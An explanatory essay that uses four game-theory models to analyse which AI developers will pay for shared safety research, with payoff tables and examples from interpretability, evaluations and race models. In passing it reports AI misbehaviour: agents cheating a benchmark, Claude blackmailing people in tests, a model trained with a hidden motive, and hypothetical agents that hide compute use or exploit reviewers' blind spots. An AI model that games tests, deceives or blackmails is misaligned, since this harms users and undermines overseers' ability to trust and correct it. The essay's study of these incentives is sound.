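# Who provides shared AI safety research? Snowdrift, volunteer's dilemma and stag hunt models of AI developers

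## What are safety spillovers, and what are the four games?

AI safety research is work to find out whether an AI system will behave dangerously and to prevent it from doing so. Much of this work happens inside the competing companies (developers, or labs) that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Some of it helps only the developer that does it, such as a repair to its own training data. Other work could help every developer once one of them has produced and released it. A tool, test, finding or method of this kind is a safety good, and somebody has to pay for it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has four standard models that might describe who will pay: the volunteer's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

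### A tool that rivals can use

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a tool for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes these before it produces words again. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn activations, which people cannot easily read, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the description scores.

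Anthropic tried the tool on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor using the tool uncovered the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for corroboration before trusting them. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it requires reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on two copies of a language model.

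Anthropic used the tool to audit two of its own models before release. It then gave away the training code and finished versions for several open models, whose weights anyone can download, including some from competitors. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, runs the tool on Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

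A spillover is the benefit that Google or Meta can get from this work without having paid for it. A developer that wants the tool for a new model still has to pay to train the tool on that model, but it can skip the research.

Spillovers between the same companies have also gone the other way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents software for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer. The software's analyses of Google's Gemma model rely on components from Google's Gemma Scope project. Google researchers McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) then trained some of the new tools in *Gemma Scope 2* using the cross-layer transcoder, a design they credit to Anthropic. Such releases can be expensive. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project meant storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, the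 adjustable numbers in a model.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. The published code fully meets the first condition, because any number of laboratories can copy it without using it up. The hosted version meets it less well, because computing time is limited, and Neuronpedia limits each user to 120 requests an hour by default.

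The second half of the definition holds only after publication. Until May 2026, Anthropic could exclude every rival by not publishing. A developer therefore faces three separate decisions: whether to produce a piece of safety research, whether to publish it, and whether to adopt it in its own products, which it may slow down. In the games below, "provide" means produce and publish. It doesn't include adoption, which has different downsides.

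Free riding is using a shared good without contributing to its cost. If every developer hopes to free ride, the good may never be produced. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because the costs are fixed and upfront, while much of the benefit goes to others. This is standard economic reasoning and the usual argument for public research grants.

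This doesn't settle how large the shortfall will be, though, because a provider also uses its own tool. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misbehaviour in its current models and to catch it as it happens. Such a developer might fund the work even if all its rivals used the results for free. Its decision would depend on how much it benefits, what the work costs, and what it expects the others to do.

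### How to read the tables

Two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to provide an interpretability tool without knowing what the other will do. The tool's benefit to each developer is *b*, the cost of producing it is *c*, and the number of developers is *n*, which is 2 for now. The benefit is 10 in all four games. The units are arbitrary, and only comparisons between the numbers matter.

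Four letters stand for what a developer ends up with:

- *T* (temptation): it free rides on the other's work.
- *R* (reward): both provide.
- *S* (the "sucker's payoff"): it provides alone.
- *P* (punishment): neither provides.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. To find one, we work out A's best reply to each of B's choices, then B's best reply to each of A's. A cell of the table is an equilibrium if each developer's choice is its best reply to the other's. Mixed equilibria, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities, are covered later, along with groups larger than two.

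The tables set two quantities to zero, though both matter a good deal for real companies. The competitive loss *k* is what a provider loses when a rival uses its work without having contributed to it. The private return *r* is a benefit that only the provider gains, such as reputation or recruits.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose building the tool lowers a developer's payoff by 2, and one tool is enough. If both developers build it, each loses the full 2 and the second tool adds nothing. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

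| | B provides | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A provides** | 8, 8 | 8, 10 |
| **A does not** | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |

If B provides, A gets 8 by providing and 10 by free riding, so A should free ride. If B does not provide, A gets 8 by providing and 0 by not providing, so A should provide. The same holds for B. The game has two equilibria, and in each, exactly one developer provides the research.

Either equilibrium gives the two developers a combined 18, the highest total in the table. But each prefers the one in which the other builds the tool, and nothing in the game determines which one they reach. They may both wait and get nothing, or both lose patience and build the same tool, for a total of 16.

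The sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced the game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). He connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists described in the 1960s when studying why witnesses to an emergency fail to help. He also pointed out that, unlike in other social traps, no player has a choice that is best regardless of what the others do. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, writes the payoffs as *U* for a free rider, *U* − *K* for a volunteer and zero for everyone if nobody volunteers. The table above uses *U* = 10 and *K* = 2. Economists call this kind of good, whose level depends on the largest single contribution, a best-shot good.

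### Snowdrift, also known as chicken

Now let the developers split the work if both take part. The tool still costs 2, but two providers pay 1 each.

| | B provides | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A provides** | 9, 9 | 8, 10 |
| **A does not** | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |

Only one cell has changed, and the best replies are the same as before. If the other developer provides, free riding yields 10 and providing yields 9. If the other developer does nothing, providing yields 8 and doing nothing yields 0. So there are again two equilibria, each with one provider.

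Two providers now get 18 in total, the same as one provider and one free rider, so duplication is no longer a failure. The main concern is that neither developer provides the research. A lesser concern is that one developer may do all the work on research that both use.

The snowdrift game is named after a story in which a blizzard traps two drivers on either side of a snowdrift. Each has a shovel. In the version on EvoLudo, a tutorial site by the mathematician Christoph Hauert, each driver would rather sit in the warm car while the other digs, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck until spring. The economist Robert Sugden developed the game in a 1986 book on how social norms emerge. Biologists adopted it because many animals that seem to cooperate benefit enough from the act themselves to make it worthwhile, according to *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation* (Beraldo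 and Sugden, 2015). One of EvoLudo's examples is yeast, whose cells secrete an enzyme that releases food from their surroundings. Neighbouring cells can eat the food without making the enzyme, but a cell whose neighbours don't make it does better to make its own.

Snowdrift and the volunteer's dilemma are closely related, and a small literature studies games that fall between them. In Weesie and Franzen's *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (1998), volunteers divide the cost. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost of volunteering falls exponentially as more people volunteer.

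Chicken is the snowdrift game with a different story. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Swerving corresponds to providing. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, next best when both swerve, worse when swerving alone, and worst in a crash. The payoff order is therefore *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*, as in snowdrift. In the volunteer's dilemma, *R* and *S* are equal because a volunteer does no better when the other player also volunteers. EvoLudo prefers the snowdrift story because swerving produces nothing, so it isn't naturally read as cooperation.

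Chicken shows the advantage of committing first, which is harder to see in the friendlier story. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other driver to swerve. Similarly, a developer that could convince its rival that it will never build the tool would leave the rival to choose between building it alone, for a payoff of 8, and going without it, for a payoff of 0. A developer could therefore use a small safety budget to strengthen its bargaining position.

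### The prisoner's dilemma

If the tool's cost rises from 2 to 12 and two providers still split it, a developer working alone spends more than the tool is worth to it, while two working together spend 6 each.

| | B provides | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A provides** | 4, 4 | −2, 10 |
| **A does not** | 10, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B provides, A gets 4 by providing and 10 by free riding. If B does not provide, A loses 2 by providing and gets 0 by not providing. A does better by not providing in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for neither to provide, which gives both 0, although both would get 4 if both provided.

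Unlike in the two games above, the developers in this game could know each other's plans perfectly and still end up with no tool. Talking helps only if it leads to a commitment that somebody can enforce.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and their colleague Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners soon afterwards. Scientific American's *Who should shovel the snow?* describes police who separate two accomplices in a robbery and invite each to inform on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both do worse than if they had kept quiet.

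Textbooks usually build the prisoner's dilemma differently. In Doebeli and Hauert (2005), *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, a cooperator incurs a cost to provide a benefit that goes only to the other player. On that assumption, even a low-cost tool would produce a prisoner's dilemma. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, a lone provider would lose 2. A developer that uses its own interpretability tool also benefits from it, so the table above needs a high cost to reach the same ranking, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

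### The stag hunt

Some safety work is useless unless everyone takes part. For example, two developers might agree to exchange reports of dangerous behaviour in a common format, which works only if both use it. Suppose taking part lowers a developer's payoff by 2, and each receives a benefit of 10 only if both take part.

| | B provides | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A provides** | 8, 8 | −2, 0 |
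| **A does not** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B provides, A gets 8 by also providing and 0 by staying out. If B stays out, A loses 2 by providing and nothing by staying out. Each developer's best reply is to do what the other does. There are again two equilibria, but here either both provide or neither does. Neither is tempted to free ride, because a developer that stays out gets nothing when only the other provides. The risk is that both stay out because each is afraid of being the only provider.

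The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but who would leave it for a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) turns this story into a model of the social contract and argues that philosophers have neglected it in favour of the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row. It also appears in Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a meadow, which two people can agree to do but a thousand cannot. Economists use the term "weakest-link good" for a good whose level depends on the smallest contribution.

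The payoffs determine how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before it makes sense to do the same. In Skyrms's example, a hare is worth 3, a share of the deer 4, and hunting deer alone 0. A hunter who thinks the other is as likely to desert as to stay expects 2 from hunting deer, and so hunts hare instead. In the developers' table, a developer with the same doubt expects 3 from providing (half of 8, less half of 2) and 0 from staying out. It should provide as long as it thinks the chance of the other joining is above one in five. This is a fairly easy stag hunt, and a more burdensome contribution or a smaller benefit would make it harder.

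### Why the label matters

A remedy that works in one of these games can do harm in another. In biologists' models, cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma can survive in clusters when players interact only with their neighbours, but EvoLudo reports that this structure tends to reduce the number of cooperators in the snowdrift game. Researchers had assumed for years that it generally favours cooperation.

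Subsidies have much the same effect. Suppose a government pays 3 to any developer that provides the tool. This helps in the prisoner's dilemma, where it raises the payoff for providing alone from −2 to 1, so one developer has reason to build the tool even if the other does nothing. In the volunteer's dilemma, the same grant raises the payoff for providing to 11 whatever the other developer does, compared with 10 for free riding. Both developers therefore build the tool, and the government spends 6 to get two copies when one was enough and costs only 2 to build. It would have been cheaper to settle which developer builds it.

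The effect of an announcement also depends on the game. Suppose A says it will build the tool, and B believes it. In the volunteer's dilemma, B then doesn't build, which avoids wasted effort. B doesn't build in snowdrift either, but there this leaves A with all the work. In the stag hunt, B joins A in building the tool. In the prisoner's dilemma, B has no reason to believe A, and would free ride if it did.

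The stag hunt also has the cheapest remedy of the four games. Someone with a good reputation promises to pay 3 to any developer that contributes alone. A lone contributor then ends up with 1 instead of −2, so both developers can safely contribute, and if both do, the promise costs nothing.

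## Which game fits which kind of safety work?

The same piece of safety work can look like several different games until somebody estimates the payoffs. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare 1,612 entries in a public list of AI risks with six simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. The model found strategic interaction between several parties in 604 entries and matched each of those with three games on average. Some of the overlap comes from the method, because the model was told to be inclusive, but a plausible story about rival developers still isn't enough to pick a game.

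Four questions narrow the choice:

1. Is one provider enough, do contributions add up, or does the least careful developer set the level?
2. Is the work worth its cost to a single developer, so that *b* is greater than *c*?
3. How much does a provider lose to its rivals (*k*), and how much does it gain that they do not (*r*)?
4. Could the developer do the work and keep it secret?

### How do contributions combine?

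Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, supply depends on the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it depends on the largest, as when many people try for an important prize and only one has to win it.

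Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, put all three rules into one formula. Party *i* puts in effort *xᵢ* at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit, and a working system is worth *vᵢ* to it. If *P*(*F*) is the probability that the system works, party *i* gets

*P*(*F*) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

where *F* is the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort or the largest effort. When efforts add up, or when only the largest counts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. When the smallest effort counts, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level, because nobody gains by doing more than the least willing party. Varian's result assumes that effort can rise a little at a time. If a tool either exists or doesn't, both equilibria of the volunteer's dilemma survive, even if one developer values the tool more.

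AI Impacts (2016) applied a similar scheme to advanced AI, using five classes of global public good from the economist Scott Barrett. Three of them match Hirshleifer's rules. The other two are mutual restraint, where countries must refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they must do the same thing, such as following one standard for oil tankers. AI Impacts classed the technical problem of making a superhuman AI safe as a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids, and expected some country to make a substantial attempt at it unless a race got in the way. It classed the need for countries not to seize the benefits of such an AI for themselves as mutual restraint. However, it was considering governments, and a company's interpretability tool solves much less of the problem than an asteroid defence would.

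Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is worse for best-shot goods than for goods whose contributions add up, and milder for weakest-link goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) later found the same ranking of free riding in the laboratory, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

Both views can be right, because a shared good can exist and still be worse than it should be. Suppose the first version of a tool costs 2 and is worth 10 to each of two developers, and refining it would cost another 4 and add 3 to its value for each. Either developer would build the first version rather than go without. Neither would pay 4 for a refinement that gains them only 3, although together they would gain 6.

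Goods that add up can produce several games, depending on how fast the returns fall. Take a suite of safety tests that costs 2:

- If every suite is worth 3 to each developer, both developers build one whatever the other does.
- If every suite is worth 1.5 to each, a lone builder loses 0.5, two builders get 1 each and a free rider gets 1.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If the first suite is worth 3 to each and a second adds only 1, a free rider gets 3, two builders get 2 each and a lone builder gets 1. This is a snowdrift game.

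Real goods rarely fit one rule exactly. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, for which the smallest or largest contribution, respectively, counts most but the others still count. For example, a second interpretability method may catch a few problems that the first misses.

### Would one developer pay for it alone?

Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives a test for goods that are either supplied or not. If the country that benefits most gains more than the whole cost, somebody will probably supply the good. The United States alone had enough to gain from the polio vaccine to justify the whole cost. Many vaccines for tropical diseases don't meet this condition, since rich countries gain little from them. If the cost exceeds the largest single benefit but not the sum of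 all the benefits, the countries have to coordinate their contributions, as European states did to build the particle physics laboratory CERN.

A developer has a reason to build a shared tool alone only if its own benefit, *b*, exceeds the cost, *c*. The tool in the prisoner's dilemma costs 12 but gives each developer only 10, so none has a reason to build it. Adding more developers who each gain 10 makes the tool more valuable to the industry but doesn't change this.

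The benefit *b* includes only what the developer itself gains, which may be a small part of the work's total value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. If a safeguard were worth 1,000 to the public but only 1 to the developer, and cost the developer 2, the developer would not provide it.

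Everyday errors are different because customers notice them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies therefore invest in safety, and competition generally pushes them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees don't fully reflect what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model supports a sizeable *b* for rude or unreliable chatbots but gives no evidence about rare disasters.

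### Competitive losses and private returns

A developer that provides alone gets *b* − *c* + *r* − *k*. In the snowdrift game, with a benefit of 10, a cost of 2 and no private return, that is 8 − *k*. If *k* is 9, a lone provider gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when nobody provides. Two providers still get 9 each and a free rider still gets 10, so the payoffs are now ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. This happens whenever *k* exceeds 8.

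A private return has the opposite effect, much like the government grant in the previous section. Once *r* exceeds 2 in the volunteer's dilemma, providing is the best choice whatever the rival does. In snowdrift, *r* only needs to exceed 1, because two providers split the cost.

When both quantities are large, the volunteer's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The cost is 2 and the benefit 10 in every row:

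| *k* | *r* | Both provide | Free ride | Provide alone | Neither provides | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Volunteer's dilemma |
| 9 | 0 | 8 | 10 | −1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 0 | None: providing always pays |
| 12 | 3 | 11 | 10 | −1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

In the last row, a developer would like the reputation that comes with providing, but it can manage to provide only if its rival does too.

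Nobody has measured *k* for AI safety work, and opinions about it differ. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, holds that certain safety advances offer hardly any competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Makers of self-driving cars seem to disagree. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve employees who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. The employees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage for their company. The interviews don't measure how much a company would lose by sharing, but they show that people close to the data expect a loss.

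### Producing and publishing are separate decisions

A driver who clears a snowdrift clears it for everyone, but a developer can build a tool and keep it secret.

The option of secrecy changes the outcome when the competitive loss is large. With *k* at 9, a developer that builds the tool alone gets −1 if it publishes the tool and 8 if it keeps it secret. Both developers therefore build the tool in private. Building it twice wastes 2, but they avoid the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, in which neither has a tool. Secrecy doesn't help with a tool that costs 12 and is worth 10, because no developer would build it alone.

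Once the tool exists, the developer has already paid *c* and enjoys *b* whether or not it publishes. Leaving aside any benefit from making rivals safer, publishing pays only if

*r* > *k* + the cost of release

The cost of release includes the time spent documenting the code, legal review and any help that publication gives attackers. If *k* is 0.5 and the cost of release is 0.3, a developer publishes if it expects a private return of 1 but not if it expects 0.7. If the private return is zero, a developer won't release even a harmless tool when doing so takes a few days of paperwork.

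*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post whose author asked current and former employees about publication, suggests that such dull reasons are common. The author thinks that most unpublished safety work is probably explained by the time publishing takes and by results being minor. A senior Anthropic researcher said that teams weigh how useful a result is against the effort of publishing it. A former OpenAI policy researcher described a growing number of hurdles to publication, and said that publishing a problem was much harder without a solution. The post also cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. These are a handful of mostly anonymous accounts, some from 2023, but they all concern *r*, *k* and the cost of release, not the original cost of the research.

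The private return may also depend on timing, or even be negative. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a company might hold back an important result until the public cares more about safety and will give the company more credit. One reader of the post complained that after Anthropic reported tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, many news articles vilified Claude, although other companies simply hadn't published such tests.

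### Do safety failures hurt the whole industry?

A developer has another reason to publish if it suffers when a rival's model misbehaves. One contributor to an AI safety forum has built an argument on this. When a chatbot can't do a task, a competitor can show that its own model can, and the customer switches. When a chatbot blackmails a customer, a competitor can't easily show that its own model is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. Customers can also recover from a failed task by trying another model, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. The contributor concluded that developers gain by sharing safety research but not capability research, and that they will still do too little of the former because much of the benefit goes to competitors. (Sharing capability research would have effects of its own: in a race model by Gan (2026), in *Prizes,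 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, publishing it at once slows every lab down, because none can get ahead.)

A safer rival benefits the publisher. Suppose a scandal at either company would lower each company's payoff by 20, and A's tool would cut the chance of a scandal at B from 10 percent to 5 percent. Publishing is then worth 1 to A, on top of any private return. That would cover the competitive loss and release cost of 0.8 in the example above, even if A got no credit.

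There is experimental evidence that one AI's bad behaviour makes people think worse of other AIs. In the first of two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant that either did its work normally or deliberately installed malicious software at the office as an excuse for falling behind. The bad act lowered people's opinion of that kind of assistant in general, by about the same amount for chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and people judged wider groups. A bad AI still lowered their opinion of all AIs, but a bad human no longer lowered their opinion of all humans. Manoli and colleagues also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and others, in which people generalised more from an AI's mistakes in welfare decisions than from a human official's.

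These experiments support the claim that one failure hurts everyone, but they don't test whether customers can tell which company is at fault. The participants never compared two named companies or decided whether to keep a subscription. In the first experiment, they also thought worse of the offending chatbot, so its maker might well lose more than its competitors.

Another forum member objected that most safety research goes into better-judged refusals. Customers don't care whether a model can't or won't answer a harmless question, and a competitor can easily show its own model answering, so this kind of safety is a selling point like any other, and *k* is large. The reply was that this described the field as it had been about a year earlier.

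Both sides have a point, because developers now work on many kinds of failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten that are widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. In ordinary use, customers can notice several of these, such as flattery, made-up claims and misplaced confidence. They would have more trouble comparing models on covert power seeking, or on lies the models tell only under pressure.

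A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* made a similar distinction. Business customers will pay for a reliable product, but they won't pay one supplier extra for a lower risk of human extinction, since that risk falls on everybody whichever supplier they choose. The post's author replied that the two kinds of safety often go together. For example, a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks costs the customer money and is also a warning sign of something worse.

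Where the two kinds of safety work are distinct, the incentives to produce and to share each kind conflict. Developers have good reason to produce safety work that customers can see, but also to keep it from rivals. They lose little by sharing work that guards against rare disasters, but they have less reason to produce it. The forum argument therefore fits work against rare disasters much better than work that customers can see.

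### Seven kinds of safety work

The four questions give different answers for different kinds of work, and often for different stages of the same work.

| Safety work | How contributions combine | Producing it | Publishing or using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open interpretability tool | Best-shot | Volunteer's dilemma or snowdrift | Pays if the credit outweighs *k* and release costs |
| Evaluation suite | Additive, with falling returns | Snowdrift | Publication wears the tests out |
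| Red-team finding that informs attackers | Best-shot | Volunteer's dilemma | Safer to share privately until a repair exists |
| Incident report | Additive | Little extra cost | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Training method that improves the product | Best-shot | No dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Safeguard that slows the product | Best-shot | Volunteer's dilemma | Easy to publish, hard to adopt |
| Common standard | Best-shot to draft, coordination to use | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |

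An **open interpretability tool** is the closest match to the tables in the previous section. One good tool serves everyone, and a large developer has enough models of its own to justify building it. If developers can easily divide the work, for instance with one writing the software and another training the components, the game is snowdrift. A developer that shares the tool probably loses little competitive advantage, since a rival that understands its own model better doesn't automatically have a better product to sell.

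A second contribution to an **evaluation suite** adds value beyond the first. Chen and colleagues found that when training methods were tuned to a single benchmark, the improvements did not carry over to other tests, so they used three to five benchmarks for each failure. But publishing a test can spoil it, because developers can train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. Some of the AI agents in the same study cheated by building training data that imitated the benchmark. An evaluation suite is therefore not a pure public good, because heavy use by one developer can make it less informative for the rest.

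Some evaluations are also too sensitive to publish. Tests of whether a model could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can reveal national security secrets, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They were writing about states, and judged that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on methods for verifying claims about AI systems.

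A **red-team finding** comes from people who attack a model to discover its weaknesses. If one team finds an attack that works on every company's models, no other team has to find it again. But the description that helps developers repair their models also helps attackers. Suppose the description is worth 10 to each developer, but publishing it before anyone has a repair would lead to attacks that do each developer 12 in harm. Publishing would then leave every developer worse off, while a private message to the other developers would still deliver the 10. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that company lawyers might approve sharing findings with other labs that they would never approve for the public. Members of a private channel can also exclude companies that never contribute, which makes free riding harder. But the channel also shuts out small developers and independent researchers,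 who may need the warning just as much.

The developer that writes an **incident report** already knows what happened, so all the benefit goes to others, while the author bears the embarrassment and the legal risk. This is a textbook prisoner's dilemma. If writing a report lowers the author's payoff by 2 and raises the reader's by 10, two developers that exchange reports gain 8 each, but each does better by reading and not writing. Sandhaus and colleagues report that self-driving car companies rarely share more than the rules require, as this model predicts. The records also contain clues to how a company's software and data systems work, so a company that shares them bears *k* as well as the embarrassment.

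A **training method that improves the product** needs no volunteer, because every developer that can afford it will want it to improve its product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it later made chatbots useful enough to sell. Developers have less reason to publish such a method, because doing so gives competitors what *On closed-door AI safety research* calls a free capability boost, even if they ignore the safety side. Two developers with different methods might both gain from sharing them, but each would rather read the other's paper without publishing its own.

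The opposite holds for a **safeguard that slows the product**, such as an extra check before a model acts. A developer loses little by publishing the design. It might even gain (a negative *k*), since a competitor that adopts the safeguard becomes slower too. The difficulty is getting developers to adopt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a company delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. A free design doesn't remove that risk, and whether adoption is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the race between developers works.

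A **common standard**, such as the reporting format in the stag hunt example, takes only one good draft but needs many users. The table that AI Impacts took from Barrett lists standards as coordination goods, which normally need no enforcement once participation passes a threshold. Bucknall and colleagues rate standards as relatively safe for rivals to work on, because they mostly record what everyone already knows. States and companies may still fight over whose standard wins, since they tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

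Security standards are a weakest-link good if a thief can steal dangerous capabilities from whichever company guards its model worst, because the other companies then gain little from doing better. Securing nuclear materials is another example, listed in Barrett's table. Such goods need enforcement when one party doesn't care enough to reach the common level.

### What happens when AI does the research?

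All of these classifications depend on *c*, and AI agents have started to lower it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compared human researchers with AI agents on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the strong model's lost performance that a method recovered. Two human researchers reached 23 percent after seven days. A team of AI agents then reached 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

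Chen and colleagues tried something similar on their ten alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on small models and building on each other's results. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

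The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human, but the total savings are smaller than these rates suggest. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips for training, while one human idea cost up to $1,200. The agents produced many tested methods rather than one untested proposal.

A fall in cost can change which game developers are playing. If a tool is worth 10 to each developer and the cost of building it falls from 12 to 6, a developer will now build it alone rather than go without, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a snowdrift game. If the cost of a cheaper tool falls from 2 to 0.2, the game stays the same but matters much less. Two developers that build the same tool waste only 0.2, and a private return of 0.3 is enough for both to build it. Publication also matters less, because a rival that can't get the tool for free can build its own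 for 0.2.

For alignment research that a computer can grade, Anthropic concluded from its own experiment that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If so, trustworthy tests will be the scarce safety good of the next few years, and developers will gain more from sharing tests than from sharing the methods that pass them.

The cost of checking results may not fall. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no clear criterion of success, and that human judgement about it is often systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. They may also make mistakes that no human would make, or use arguments that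 no human can follow. Even if a result costs only 0.2 to produce, a checking cost of 12 means that no single developer will provide a result that anyone can rely on.

Bowkis and colleagues add that agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make related errors. If every developer relies on one finding by one model, they may all be wrong. A second check by a different team with a different model is then worth doing, even though it would count as waste in the volunteer's dilemma.

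## Why do models of the AI race often find a prisoner's dilemma?

A developer that adopts a safeguard may fall behind its rivals, even if the design is published and anyone can copy it. Formal models of the AI race mostly deal with this problem. Their players choose how fast to develop AI and how much care to take, but hardly any of the models give them the option of building a tool that rivals could also use. A prisoner's dilemma in a model without that option is evidence about speed and care, but not about who will supply shared research.

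There is a strong case that the choice between speed and care is a prisoner's dilemma. Careful testing takes time, so if the first company to reach a powerful system wins most of the market, each company benefits from testing less, whether to get ahead of careful rivals or to keep up with careless ones. When every company does this, their relative positions stay the same but their systems are more dangerous.

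### The race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned this argument into a game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing.

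Suppose two teams know they are equally capable, and losing is worth nothing to either. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, each has an even chance of winning the race and expects 0.45 of the prize. A team that drops to 0.89 is certain to win the race and expects 0.89 of the prize. Its rival then has the same reason to drop to 0.88, and so on down to zero, where disaster is certain.

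Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams, or more enmity between them, can make a disaster more likely. To their surprise, the danger can also increase when the teams know more about each other.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, applied the argument to companies. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

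They identified five things that make cooperation more likely. Four are changes in the payoffs:

- Companies gain more when all of them take care (a higher *R*).
- A company loses less by taking care alone (a higher *S*).
- It gains less by cutting corners while others take care (a lower *T*).
- Companies lose more when all of them cut corners (a lower *P*).

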